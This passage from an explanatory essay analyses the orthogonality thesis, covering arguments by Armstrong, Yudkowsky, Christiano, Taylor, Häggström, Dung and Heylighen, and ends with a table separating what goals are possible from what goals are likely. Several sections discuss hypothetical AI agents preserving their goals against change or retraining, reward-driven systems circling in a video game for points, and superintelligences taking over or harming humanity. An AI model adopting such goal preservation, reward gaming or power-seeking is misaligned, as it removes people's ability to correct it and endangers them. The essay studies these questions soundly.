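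A goal's rarity makes no difference to these arguments, because one person who has the goal is enough to show that it is possible. Armstrong observes in a footnote that if someone built an AI with a niche goal and copied it millions of times, the goal would no longer be niche. How common a possible goal is can therefore depend on what people choose to copy. Bostrom notes that a brain emulation might inherit the motivations of the person emulated. If developers emulated mostly ordinary people, they might get mostly ordinary human goals, even though emulating a serial killer would be just as possible.

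Armstrong also opens his paper by listing scientists whose ethics ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton), and says that intelligence and ethics seem to vary independently "to some extent". This claim, like Aaronson's remark about Nazi Germany, would need a count of cases to support it.

### An oracle for hire

Armstrong's argument about superintelligence uses an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose people could build a superintelligent oracle and a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI could think of possible actions, ask the oracle about the results of each, and choose the one that best achieved G. Armstrong counts the pair as a single superintelligent system with goal G. He concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is false, oracles are impossible.

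How well this works depends on who comes up with the actions. A beginner at chess usually has a few dozen legal moves and could ask about each one, so with a perfect oracle the beginner would never make a mistake. But nobody can list all the possible ways to design a spacecraft. A human-level AI would ask only about designs it could think of, and these might be much worse than the best ones. To do better, it would have to ask the oracle for a plan, and the oracle would then need to be able to plan for any goal it was given.

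Armstrong argues that any superintelligence must be able to design actions, predict their consequences and pick the best, so someone who denies the thesis has to say that this general skill is available only to systems with certain goals. He finds that implausible, and it would indeed be strange. But he has shown only that if people can build an oracle that will plan for anyone, and an AI with goal G to consult it, then they can build a superintelligent system with goal G. This condition brings the argument close to showing practical possibility, but the oracle would be equally useful to an AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of ending poverty. Which of them got to use it would depend on the oracle's owners.

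### The number of possible minds

Another argument relies on the number of possible minds and doesn't require a recipe for building one. In a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considers every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all these minds have some property has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does has the same number of chances to be true. His Arbital article uses a million bits, which gives 2^1,000,000 chances, and a companion Arbital page, *Mind design space is wide*, uses a billion yes-or-no design choices.

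"Chances" suggests a lottery with one ticket for each mind. Suppose there are N minds, and that each has the property with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one has it is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A million bits make N about 10^301,030. Even if p were only one in 10^300,000, we would expect about 10^1,030 minds with the property, and there would almost certainly be at least one. But if p is zero, the expected number is zero however large N is. Someone who thinks that no highly intelligent mind could have a certain goal thinks that p is zero, so a larger N gives them no reason to change their mind. Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers", when none of the infinitely many whole numbers does.

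Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in 2008 by limiting the claim to almost any "logically consistent" property. The limit is reasonable, but it means we have to know a property is consistent before the count can help.

In a follow-up essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he gave a version that doesn't depend on counting. A mind is a physical system, so if one mind accepts an argument, an engineer could specify another that rejects it. He imagines a transistor whose output of +3 volts signals agreement, and a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor and changes it to −3. This shows that no argument could persuade every possible mind, but not that the altered mind would be intelligent, since enough changes of this kind would leave a machine unable to think at all.

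The Arbital article tests its own arguments by asking whether they would also prove that there are minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from numbers does badly on this test, because a space of minds so large that some must want paperclips must also contain some that are wrong about arithmetic. A sceptic can accept both conclusions and still expect such minds to be weak, defective in other ways, hard to specify or unlikely to occur in the real world. The article concludes that the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis for someone who doesn't already accept orthogonality. Roughly, this is the claim that some possible minds have strange goals, with no assurance that any of them is very capable.

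One of the arguments based on Hume is no stronger. Something in a mind causes it to prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, and a mind with different causes inside it could prefer the reverse. But a mind with different causes inside it could also fail to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, so the argument applies to beliefs as much as to preferences.

Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 differs from preferring paperclips to people because the false belief leads to wrong predictions. A machine that held it would build bridges that fall down. A machine that prefers paperclips to people can predict exactly as well as one with the opposite preference, because whether paperclips or people are better makes no difference to how steel behaves. This is a much better reason to think intelligent paperclip maximisers are possible than the size of the space of minds. Yudkowsky seems to agree that the number of possible minds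 is not enough. He told Geraschenko that the count "doesn't finish the story", and that the same reasoning would also prove that there are powerful agents with circular preferences. He still finds the count useful against people who assume that every AI must be like a person.

A large number of minds can also be a tiny share of all possible minds. Suppose a million-bit mind wants paperclips whenever its first thousand bits form a certain pattern. There are 2^999,000 such minds, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, but they make up less than one in 10^300 of all million-bit minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* acknowledges that we can still ask what most minds are like, and that a property might usually hold even if a few unusual designs lack it.

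### "Extremely little constraint"

Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any feasible goal. For agents that people could build, he moves to what he calls a "still weaker thesis", that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The 2012 draft said that people "could construct" AIs with more or less any goals, so the new wording seems to weaken the claim.

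*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* treats it as an advance. Its author thinks Armstrong meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but finds it more natural to read the phrase as saying that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any set of motivations. That would be a very strong claim about likelihood. The claim that intelligence and goals are nearly independent falls between these two readings.

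High intelligence can leave every goal possible and still make one goal far more likely than the others. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, and each is equally likely in systems of low intelligence. In highly intelligent systems, 999 of the goals have a probability of one in 100,000 each, and the remaining goal has a probability of about 99 per cent. High intelligence then rules out none of the goals, but learning that a system is highly intelligent raises the probability of one goal from 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent. In this example, the claim about independence is false, and so is the claim that all goals are about equally likely.

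Armstrong's wording and arguments both favour the modest reading. He writes "could have" and calls the thesis weaker. Emulations, oracles and machines with a gunman inside are all ways to build an agent with one more goal, but none of them shows how often anyone will build one. So, on a careful reading, the second phrase is slightly weaker than the first, because it allows for a few goals that developers could never install.

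His conclusion seems to claim more. He says that anyone who wants to know a superintelligence's final goals must find them out directly, because "there are no shortcuts". This follows from his argument if he means only that intelligence can't guarantee good goals. But in the made-up example, guessing the common goal is a shortcut that works 99 times out of 100. To rule out shortcuts of that kind, he would need to show that intelligence is poor evidence about goals, and he doesn't try to.

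Armstrong's draft considered likelihood in a section on a "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", which is missing from the published paper. He predicted that by the eve of the first AIs, the thesis would "likely have pretty much collapsed". People would still be able in theory to build an AI with any goal, but they would know enough about the methods and the designers to expect particular goals, either the ones the designers wanted or specific mistaken ones. Until then, he thought, people would know too little to expect some goals over others.

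Armstrong makes a similar point more briefly in the published paper. A specific team will build the first AIs, with specific methods and aims, and he expects those methods to "focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". The team may miss the target, or hit it and later find that it wasn't what they wanted. For AI designers, he writes, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they will have to work carefully to instil the goals they value. Designers have reason to heed this warning if they could build an intelligent system with bad goals by mistake, even if such mistakes are rare.

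## Stronger versions: equal difficulty, and goals that stay fixed as intelligence grows

An intelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible and still be a poor competitor. It might need ten times as much computing power as other agents to think equally well, or it might lose interest in paperclips as it became more intelligent. People who use the orthogonality thesis often assume that neither would happen. These assumptions are stronger than the claim that such an agent is possible, but they are not claims about probability.

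### The alien's offer

Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips each plan would produce and looking for a plan that produced a lot. They would also keep eating, since they need to stay alive to make paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has the same problems to solve. *Strong orthogonality* is the claim that it need not be any worse at solving them than people would be, or, in Yudkowsky's words, that "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

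Some goals are hard for everyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is to make a cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Nobody could do this for any amount of money, so strong orthogonality can still be true if an agent that wanted it would fail too. The thesis is false if an agent that wants something does worse at it than an agent that is paid for it. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect also made it a worse planner. A paid agent wouldn't need the defect, so it would make more paperclips, and strong orthogonality would be false. Yudkowsky also counts against the thesis any special difficulty the agent has in making sure it keeps the goal, or in designing a successor that shares it. If he excluded these difficulties,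 the claim would come close to being true by definition.

The paid agent also has a final goal, presumably something it can buy with the money. If wanting anything for its own sake makes an agent less efficient, both agents have that handicap and the test won't detect it. So the test compares how two final goals affect efficiency, which is enough for asking whether some goals put an agent at a disadvantage.

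One reason to expect a disadvantage is that an agent without curiosity might be bad at science. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this argument claims to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, an agent that understands this as well as we do will study it. The reply is less convincing for research whose uses nobody can foresee, but an agent could learn from experience that such research tends to be useful.

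Yudkowsky also cites mathematical work on "tiling agents", which can reason about their own designs and build successors with the same goals. As of early 2017, the most recent of these agents needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. As an example of such growth, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits when n is ten. The agents' specifications work with any goal, so Yudkowsky thinks anyone who denies orthogonality must claim that people could make them efficient for some goals but not others. That would be a strange discovery, but designs this far from practical are weak evidence about what efficient agents are like.

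### The cost of installing a goal

Strong orthogonality is about how well an agent can pursue a goal it already has, so it can hold even if some goals are much harder to give an agent than others. For example, an agent could pursue either of two goals equally efficiently, even if a training method produces the first in one attempt out of ten and the second in one out of 10,000. Yudkowsky's article uses a separate term, "value loadability", for the claim that at least one feasible way of developing advanced AI would let people give it whatever goal they chose.

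Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* is about a third difficulty, switching goals. It addresses only orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI can change from one goal to another while it operates. Millidge distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that people can build an AI for any goal.

A planning system can have three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action will lead to, a reward function that scores the results, and a planner that searches for the action with the best score. Developers can replace the reward function without changing the other two. But planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a network to go straight from a situation to a good action. The network needs much less computation, but it has learned what works for one reward function and may do badly with another. It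 may also never have learned facts that were irrelevant to its original task. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that we shouldn't expect it by default.

This is a good reason to doubt that developers will build one general mind and then choose its goal. It doesn't count against strong orthogonality, since a machine specialised in paperclips might be extremely good at making them. Foundation models are the large general models on which developers build chatbots and other systems. One commenter on the post thought that these models have a limited version of runtime orthogonality, in that they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a human might have.

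### Ninety-five per cent, or full parity

Arbital let readers record how likely they thought a claim was, and Yudkowsky was among those who gave orthogonality 99 per cent. This confidence surprised Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend). In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, he asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a crude search program with unlimited computing power. He wrote that 99 per cent "seems clearly crazy" if the agent must also be efficient, which is what matters for forecasting.

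Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the difference in efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. A permanent loss of 5 per cent would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's. Even if the standard required only 50 per cent efficiency, Christiano thought 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality was far too high, though he would then call it "very likely".

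Christiano worried more about human values than about paperclips. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, and might have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading and undermining its overall goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could perhaps avoid this work by letting them spread. Useful algorithms might also be naturally suited to goals about sensory data, so that an agent with goals about the outside world would always have to use some of its resources to adapt them. And a complex goal might take slightly more work to pursue than a simple one. He offered these only as examples, and said the more important point was that "we really don't know what's going on here". If he is right about which goals would be at a disadvantage, most ways for strong orthogonality to be false would be bad news for people who hope to build friendly AI.

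Christiano also estimated how much a small loss of efficiency would matter. Suppose two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Their productivity varies at random, following a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If one project has relative efficiency *e*, its chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

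where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 per cent when *e* is 1. For an efficiency of 95 per cent, the chance is about 48 per cent, which is Christiano's figure. With an efficiency of 50 per cent, it falls to about 24 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how much luck is involved. If productivity typically varies by a factor of only 1.05, the project with 95 per cent efficiency wins about 23 per cent of the time. Christiano thought the loss would be "regrettable but far from catastrophic". It takes a model of the competition, however, to turn a difference in efficiency into any probability at all.

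### Goals that depend on how a mind works

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects strong orthogonality, mainly on the grounds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay as they are. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that goals converge to a single point. Ideal theories of rational agency leave the agent's utility function open, so they give no reason to expect one final goal.

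Taylor interprets strong orthogonality in terms of program length. If *K* is the number of bits in the shortest program for something, the claim becomes

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

where *c* is a constant. Taylor notes that program length would affect how likely an agent is, on the usual assumption that simpler programs are more probable. If every extra bit halves the probability, the formula makes intelligence and goals roughly independent. But a goal might reuse parts of the machinery that the agent thinks with. For example, a mind that represents the world with certain algebraic structures could describe goals about those structures cheaply. If this saved ten bits, that combination of mind and goal would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the formula implies.

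This counts against the version about program length, but it is much less damaging to Yudkowsky's version. Ten extra bits can make an agent much less probable under this weighting, with almost no effect on how complicated or slow it is or how well it works.

Taylor also argues from rationality. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started, with less money. Intelligent agents should tend to lose such preferences and become more like the consistent maximisers of decision theory, while less intelligent agents may be unable to do so. So intelligence does seem to affect the structure of an agent's preferences. But a consistent agent can want paperclips as easily as world peace, so the argument gives little reason to think intelligence affects what the agent wants.

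Taylor's argument about *ontology*, an agent's theory of what exists, bears more directly on the content of goals. Someone who cares about the fate of souls and then decides there are none has to work out what, if anything, to care about instead. Taylor thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence, and less so for a mind that sees the world in terms of more fundamental physics. Researchers have looked for ways to translate old goals into new ontologies, but Taylor finds the existing solutions unsatisfying and would reconsider given a better one. The argument makes it plausible that goals change as understanding improves, but not that they all change in the same direction.

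### Paperclips under competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but rejects "empirical orthogonality", its term for the claim that arbitrary dumb goals are still a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. The author expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open as ends in themselves, though these agents needn't be friendly to humans.

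The argument is that pursuing paperclips carries a "compute penalty", because a paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly. Even a small penalty could matter if the competition lasted long enough. If two populations of agents start out equal and one grows 1 per cent faster per generation, it will be about 21,000 times as large as the other after 1,000 generations. In Christiano's single contest, by contrast, a 5 per cent disadvantage barely changed the odds.

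But the work of keeping track of what counts as a paperclip would not refute strong orthogonality as Yudkowsky defines it. An agent that the alien pays to make paperclips has to do the same work as it learns more physics, so this is part of the difficulty of the goal for both the paid agent and the one that simply wants paperclips. Other burdens may not fall equally on the two, although the paid agent would also have to protect its desire for whatever it wanted to buy. Yudkowsky's claim is also about which agents are possible and how well they could work, so it can be true even if most of them would lose to agents that only wanted power.

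The author considers lock-in the strongest objection. An agent with a stupid goal might win once, eliminate its rivals and face no further competition. The author answers that staying in control of everything would be a very hard problem that demanded ever more intelligence. That may be true, but an agent can become more intelligent in order to protect its paperclips, so this doesn't show that it would start to value intelligence for its own sake. A commenter also doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants are enormously successful without much of it, and huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

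The post lists results that would count against its view, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in ontology, or agents with narrow goals routinely beating agents that optimise for intelligence.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that goals stay fixed as intelligence rises. A ball can be placed anywhere in a bowl, but it rolls to the bottom when released. Similarly, an agent could start with almost any goal, but its goals might shift toward particular ones as it becomes more intelligent. Armstrong defends a claim about which agents can exist and doesn't address how their goals change.

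The usual argument that goals would stay fixed is that an agent would choose to keep them, because it has to judge any new goal by the goals it has now. In Yudkowsky's version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a philanthropist because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result.

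Häggström defends this reasoning but describes a challenge from the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems was more worthwhile. Häggström answered that the final goal of an agent that did this had never really been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He concedes there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

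The argument also shows only that an agent would *want* to keep its goal. As Geraschenko pointed out on Arbital, it doesn't follow that the agent can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping it. An agent might fail to foresee how learning new physics would change its values. And if developers retrain a model, its goals may change even if it would have chosen to keep them.

### Incompleteness and convergence

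Armstrong distinguishes two possible limits on people's power to choose a superintelligence's goals. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of current human motivations. Either claim would contradict his thesis about the AIs people could build, but he thinks people are often really arguing about convergence.

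Armstrong thinks convergence sounds plausible mainly because of how people describe it. It may seem reasonable that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but it seems ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He cites an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong also points out that designers who expected convergence would try to prevent it, since a designer with goal G wants a superintelligence that keeps goal G. Convergence would require these attempts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even though superintelligences with those goals are possible and the designers know about the problem. He finds this very unlikely. He thinks the argument also works against incompleteness, but less well, since it is more plausible that designers could not give a superintelligence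 some types of goal.

Designers often fail to prevent things they are trying to prevent, so their efforts are only moderately good evidence. But Armstrong adds that their failure wouldn't be a reason to expect convergence, since accidents and faulty programming could just as well lead to a wider range of goals than anyone intended. His case is strong against the claim that *all* superintelligences would converge on a few goals, but much weaker against the claim that 80 per cent of them would.

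Häggström, crediting Armstrong with the idea, treats an AI's final goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals over time and may settle at a convergence point. He suggests that under the orthogonality thesis most points are possible convergence points, while on the strongest moral view there is only one, the goal that objective morality prescribes. There could also be some number in between, or none if goals never stop changing. With an intermediate number, designers would need to find out which convergence points were good and start the AI in the *basin of attraction* of one of them, the set of starting goals that lead to it.

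This links orthogonality to how goals change more closely than Bostrom's wording does, since a goal can be possible at every level of intelligence even if an agent wouldn't keep it. The number of end points also doesn't determine how likely each one is. Suppose there are two, and 90 per cent of possible starting goals lead to the first. If developers nearly always give their systems starting goals from the other 10 per cent, nearly all those systems will end up at the second.

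### Moral truths as an end point

The most serious argument for a single end point relies on moral realism. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems to be making a mistake, and a moral realist can say that enough thought would correct it. The same might be true of an agent that cares only about paperclips. To take over the world, it would need advanced mathematics, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. It can't learn either by observation alone. The realist can argue that if it grasps these truths by reasoning, it should also be able to grasp what is worth wanting. Humans seem to offer a precedent, since evolution shaped us to reproduce, yet we have reasoned our way to other aims.

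Mistakes in mathematics, like the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, spoil an agent's predictions, but indifference to suffering doesn't. An agent could also know a moral truth without acting on it. Häggström lists three conditions that must all hold: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't dismiss it, and admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

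Dung considers whether many philosophers accept the premises. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent of them would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

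Dung's main reply is that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. He considers an *amoralist*, someone who understands moral theory perfectly but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists allow that such people could exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is sincerely making a moral judgement. Similarly, a superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics and still kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

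This reply works if internalism is a claim about what to call a moral judgement. It doesn't refute a realist who thinks that a real grasp of moral truth changes what an agent wants, and that an agent without it must also be worse at other kinds of reasoning. Dung discusses such a view from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, superintelligent systems might have moral abilities by default, though not necessarily. Dung accepts that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but answers that moral ability is different from moral motivation.

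Humans revise their goals, so Dung has to explain why an AI might not. He suggests human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers may be an exception, though they still get hungry. He also thinks AI systems may differ from people in this respect.

Dung argues that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or learn, certain abilities. Current methods give some reason to doubt that it does. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function they choose, as long as it doesn't give rewards too rarely. For example, some systems have learned to move in circles in a video game because that earned points. But Dung leaves open whether such varied reward functions could also produce the broad real-world abilities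 of a superintelligence. He adds that it is harder to say what final goal a system would have if developers trained it in other ways.

### Values as a way of thinking

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that broad abilities do depend on values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, far too many to examine. The real world offers even more possibilities, so Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant before it starts to reason. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating all the consequences of eating it.

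On this view, large language models are intelligent because they absorb values and knowledge together from human writing. If someone asks for a way to make as many paperclips as possible, the model generates plausible next steps, and Heylighen thinks there is zero probability that it will suggest using human flesh. An agent that judged everything by a single goal would lose this guidance and face more options than it could evaluate.

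Heylighen is right that no agent can consider everything, but it doesn't follow that the filter has to contain human values. A chess program can learn which moves are worth examining in order to win at chess. A paperclip maximiser would need to judge relevance much more broadly, and might need to understand in detail what people care about, but it could use that understanding as a means to making paperclips. The claim of zero probability is also too strong, since a continuation that a model makes very unlikely is still possible.

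Heylighen's account of language models gives a reason to expect capable systems to have human-like values, at least if developers train them on human writing. But the systems would get their values from the same text as their abilities, not necessarily from being intelligent. A system trained differently might be just as intelligent without having those values.

### What each claim would do to an estimate

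Suppose nine out of ten attempts to build AI produce a system with goal A, the tenth produces one with goal B, and the two goals are equally tractable. If every system is as efficient as strong orthogonality allows, and nothing else favours either goal, the systems that become highly capable will still divide nine to one. If goal A instead halves a system's chance of becoming highly capable, A's share falls from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent. Under strong orthogonality, then, a forecaster would not adjust the estimate for differences in efficiency, but would still need another source for the nine-to-one split. If 99 out of 100 attempts had produced goal B, the same reasoning would have made B the likely goal.

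The claim that goals stay fixed can also be applied to an existing estimate of how common each goal is. If no system changes its goal as it becomes more intelligent, each ends with the goal it started with. But the proportion of systems with each goal can still change. If there are 100 early systems, half with goal A and half with goal B, developers might choose 40 of the first group and 10 of the second to make more intelligent. No system changes its goal, but 80 per cent of the highly intelligent ones have goal A.

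If goals change as intelligence grows, a forecaster needs to know what they become and how many systems start out on each path. A single end point would make this much easier, because every system that reached it would have the same goal, but the forecaster would still need to know what that goal was. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world where objective morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed that morality might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

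Häggström recommends giving the Moral Realism Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. For example, suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true. If they think it has a 30 per cent chance of being true, their overall estimate is 7 per cent. That estimate depends mostly on the 10 per cent figure, which neither strong orthogonality nor the stability of goals can provide.

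## Why a possibility claim leaves the likelihood of goals open

Two people can agree that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal and still disagree about which goals such systems are likely to have. One might expect nearly all of them to be benevolent while the other expects almost none to be. A small made-up example shows that both views are consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

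### Three worlds

Suppose AI systems come in two levels of intelligence and can have only four final goals: helping people, making paperclips, calculating digits of pi and counting grains of sand. The first goal is benign, but we assume that a powerful system with any of the others would do great harm. The table describes three imaginary worlds. Each row gives the percentage of systems at one level of intelligence that have each goal.

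| World and level of intelligence | Helping people | Paperclips | Digits of pi | Grains of sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, high | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, low | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| B, high | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| C, low | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C, high | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every combination occurs in every world, so the thesis is true in all three. But highly intelligent systems are benign 97 per cent of the time in worlds A and C, and only 1 per cent of the time in world B. There is nothing special about these figures. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, we can set

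$$P(\text{helping people} \mid \text{high intelligence}) = p$$

and give each of the other goals a probability of (1 − *p*)/3. All four goals remain possible whatever *p* is. Someone who knows only that the thesis is true therefore can't work out *p*, or even whether it is more than a half.

In world C, intelligence predicts goals very well. A system of low intelligence is benign a quarter of the time, while a highly intelligent one almost always is. So the thesis is compatible with a strong tendency for intelligent systems to be benign. It is also compatible with the opposite tendency, since we could change the last row to 1, 33, 33 and 33.

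If Railton is right that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, the real world might resemble world C. Dung grants that this might conflict with the spirit of the thesis, and that it would undermine arguments for existential risk from AI. So the thesis can be true even if the arguments that rely on it fail.

Statistical independence between intelligence and goals also leaves the likelihood of each goal open, as worlds A and B show. In each world the two rows are identical, so learning how intelligent a system is doesn't help us predict its goal. Yet nearly every system is benign in world A and harmful in world B. So if someone proved that intelligence and goals were independent, we still wouldn't know how likely a system was to be harmful.

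Müller and Cannon illustrate orthogonality with chess computers, which differ in intelligence but all have the same goal. The example is unintentionally an extreme case, since intelligence and goals are independent here only because the goals don't vary at all. Knowing a chess computer's strength doesn't help us predict its goal, because we already know what the goal is.

People sometimes have a third idea in mind, that goals are *evenly spread*, so each is about as likely as any other. The four goals are evenly spread among the less intelligent systems in world C. If they were evenly spread at both levels, intelligence and goals would be independent, and 75 per cent of systems would be harmful, but only because three of the four goals on the list happen to be harmful. Independence doesn't imply an even spread, though, as world A shows.

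When goals vary continuously, a possible goal can even have probability zero. Suppose a system cares about both human welfare and paperclips, and the weight it gives to welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. If all weights are equally likely, each exact weight has probability zero, although the system must have one of them. Forecasters therefore have to estimate probabilities for ranges of weights. Here, the chance that the weight on welfare is below 0.1 is 10 per cent. If instead the chance of a weight below *w* is *w*¹⁰, high weights are much more likely and the chance of a weight below 0.1 is one in ten billion, even though the same weights are possible.

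### Three theses under one name

The mistake of treating a possibility as a likelihood is harder to notice in prose than in a table. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is largely about this mistake. It argues that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often make a "motte and bailey" argument about AI. Someone who argues in this way makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has gone.

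The motte is the thesis about theoretical possibility, and the "inner bailey" is the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The "outer bailey" is the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to share human aims. The author considers the inner bailey plausible but thinks it needs separate evidence, which arguments about theoretical possibility don't provide.

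The outer bailey combines two claims, independence and almost certain disaster, that worlds A and B separate. In world A, intelligence and goals are unrelated, but nearly every system is benign. To get from independence to almost certain disaster, one must also assume that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of all possible goals, and that a superintelligence's goal is like a random draw from the whole. The author mentions these assumptions when explaining the outer bailey, but elsewhere the post partly repeats the confusion it was written to expose, treating "not correlated" as enough to make friendly AI very unlikely.

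The author's two small polls gave conflicting results, and the author's best guess is that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be about the independence of intelligence and goals. The polls asked how the two are related, so they can't show how many respondents also thought benign goals were rare.

Some of the confusion probably comes from how experts describe the thesis. In his paper's abstract, Armstrong presents it as the idea that artificial agents' goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", but he goes on to defend a claim about which agents can exist. The post gives three more examples, which may be wrong in different ways or not wrong at all.

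The first comes from *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), in which Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compare the cost-effectiveness of work on AI safety and on food supplies for a global disaster. In a passage quoted in the post, they call an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom. "Arbitrary" could mean either Bostrom's thesis, that the goals could be anything, or the separate claim that no goal is much more likely than another. The difference matters for their comparison because the value of AI safety work depends on how likely a disaster is without it.

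The second is from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In the scenario most closely associated with *Superintelligence*, a single AI rapidly improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. MacAskill writes that this AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. This is a claim about likelihood, but not quite a prediction of disaster, since two people's aims are seldom exactly the same and most people manage to live alongside each other.

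The third is an online comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to "hit the target" without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny section of an enormous space. The question is reasonable, but it assumes that the size of the section indicates the chance of hitting it. An archery target takes up very little of a field, yet good archers hit it most of the time. Similarly, the range of possible goals doesn't show how good AI developers are at hitting their target.

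Critics can also see this mistake in arguments that don't make it. One commenter on the post quoted an argument that Yudkowsky had put to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky started from the orthogonality thesis, added that AIs with very different goals would have reason to harm us and that their abilities might grow very quickly, and concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The commenter objected that this shows only that AI won't *necessarily* share our goals. Cars could in principle have any goals too, the commenter said, but this has almost no bearing on the goals they will actually have. The objection is correct about the quoted steps. But another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence introduces "further reasons" why the problem might be hard to solve, which the first commenter hadn't seen.

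### What the first superintelligence "may" want

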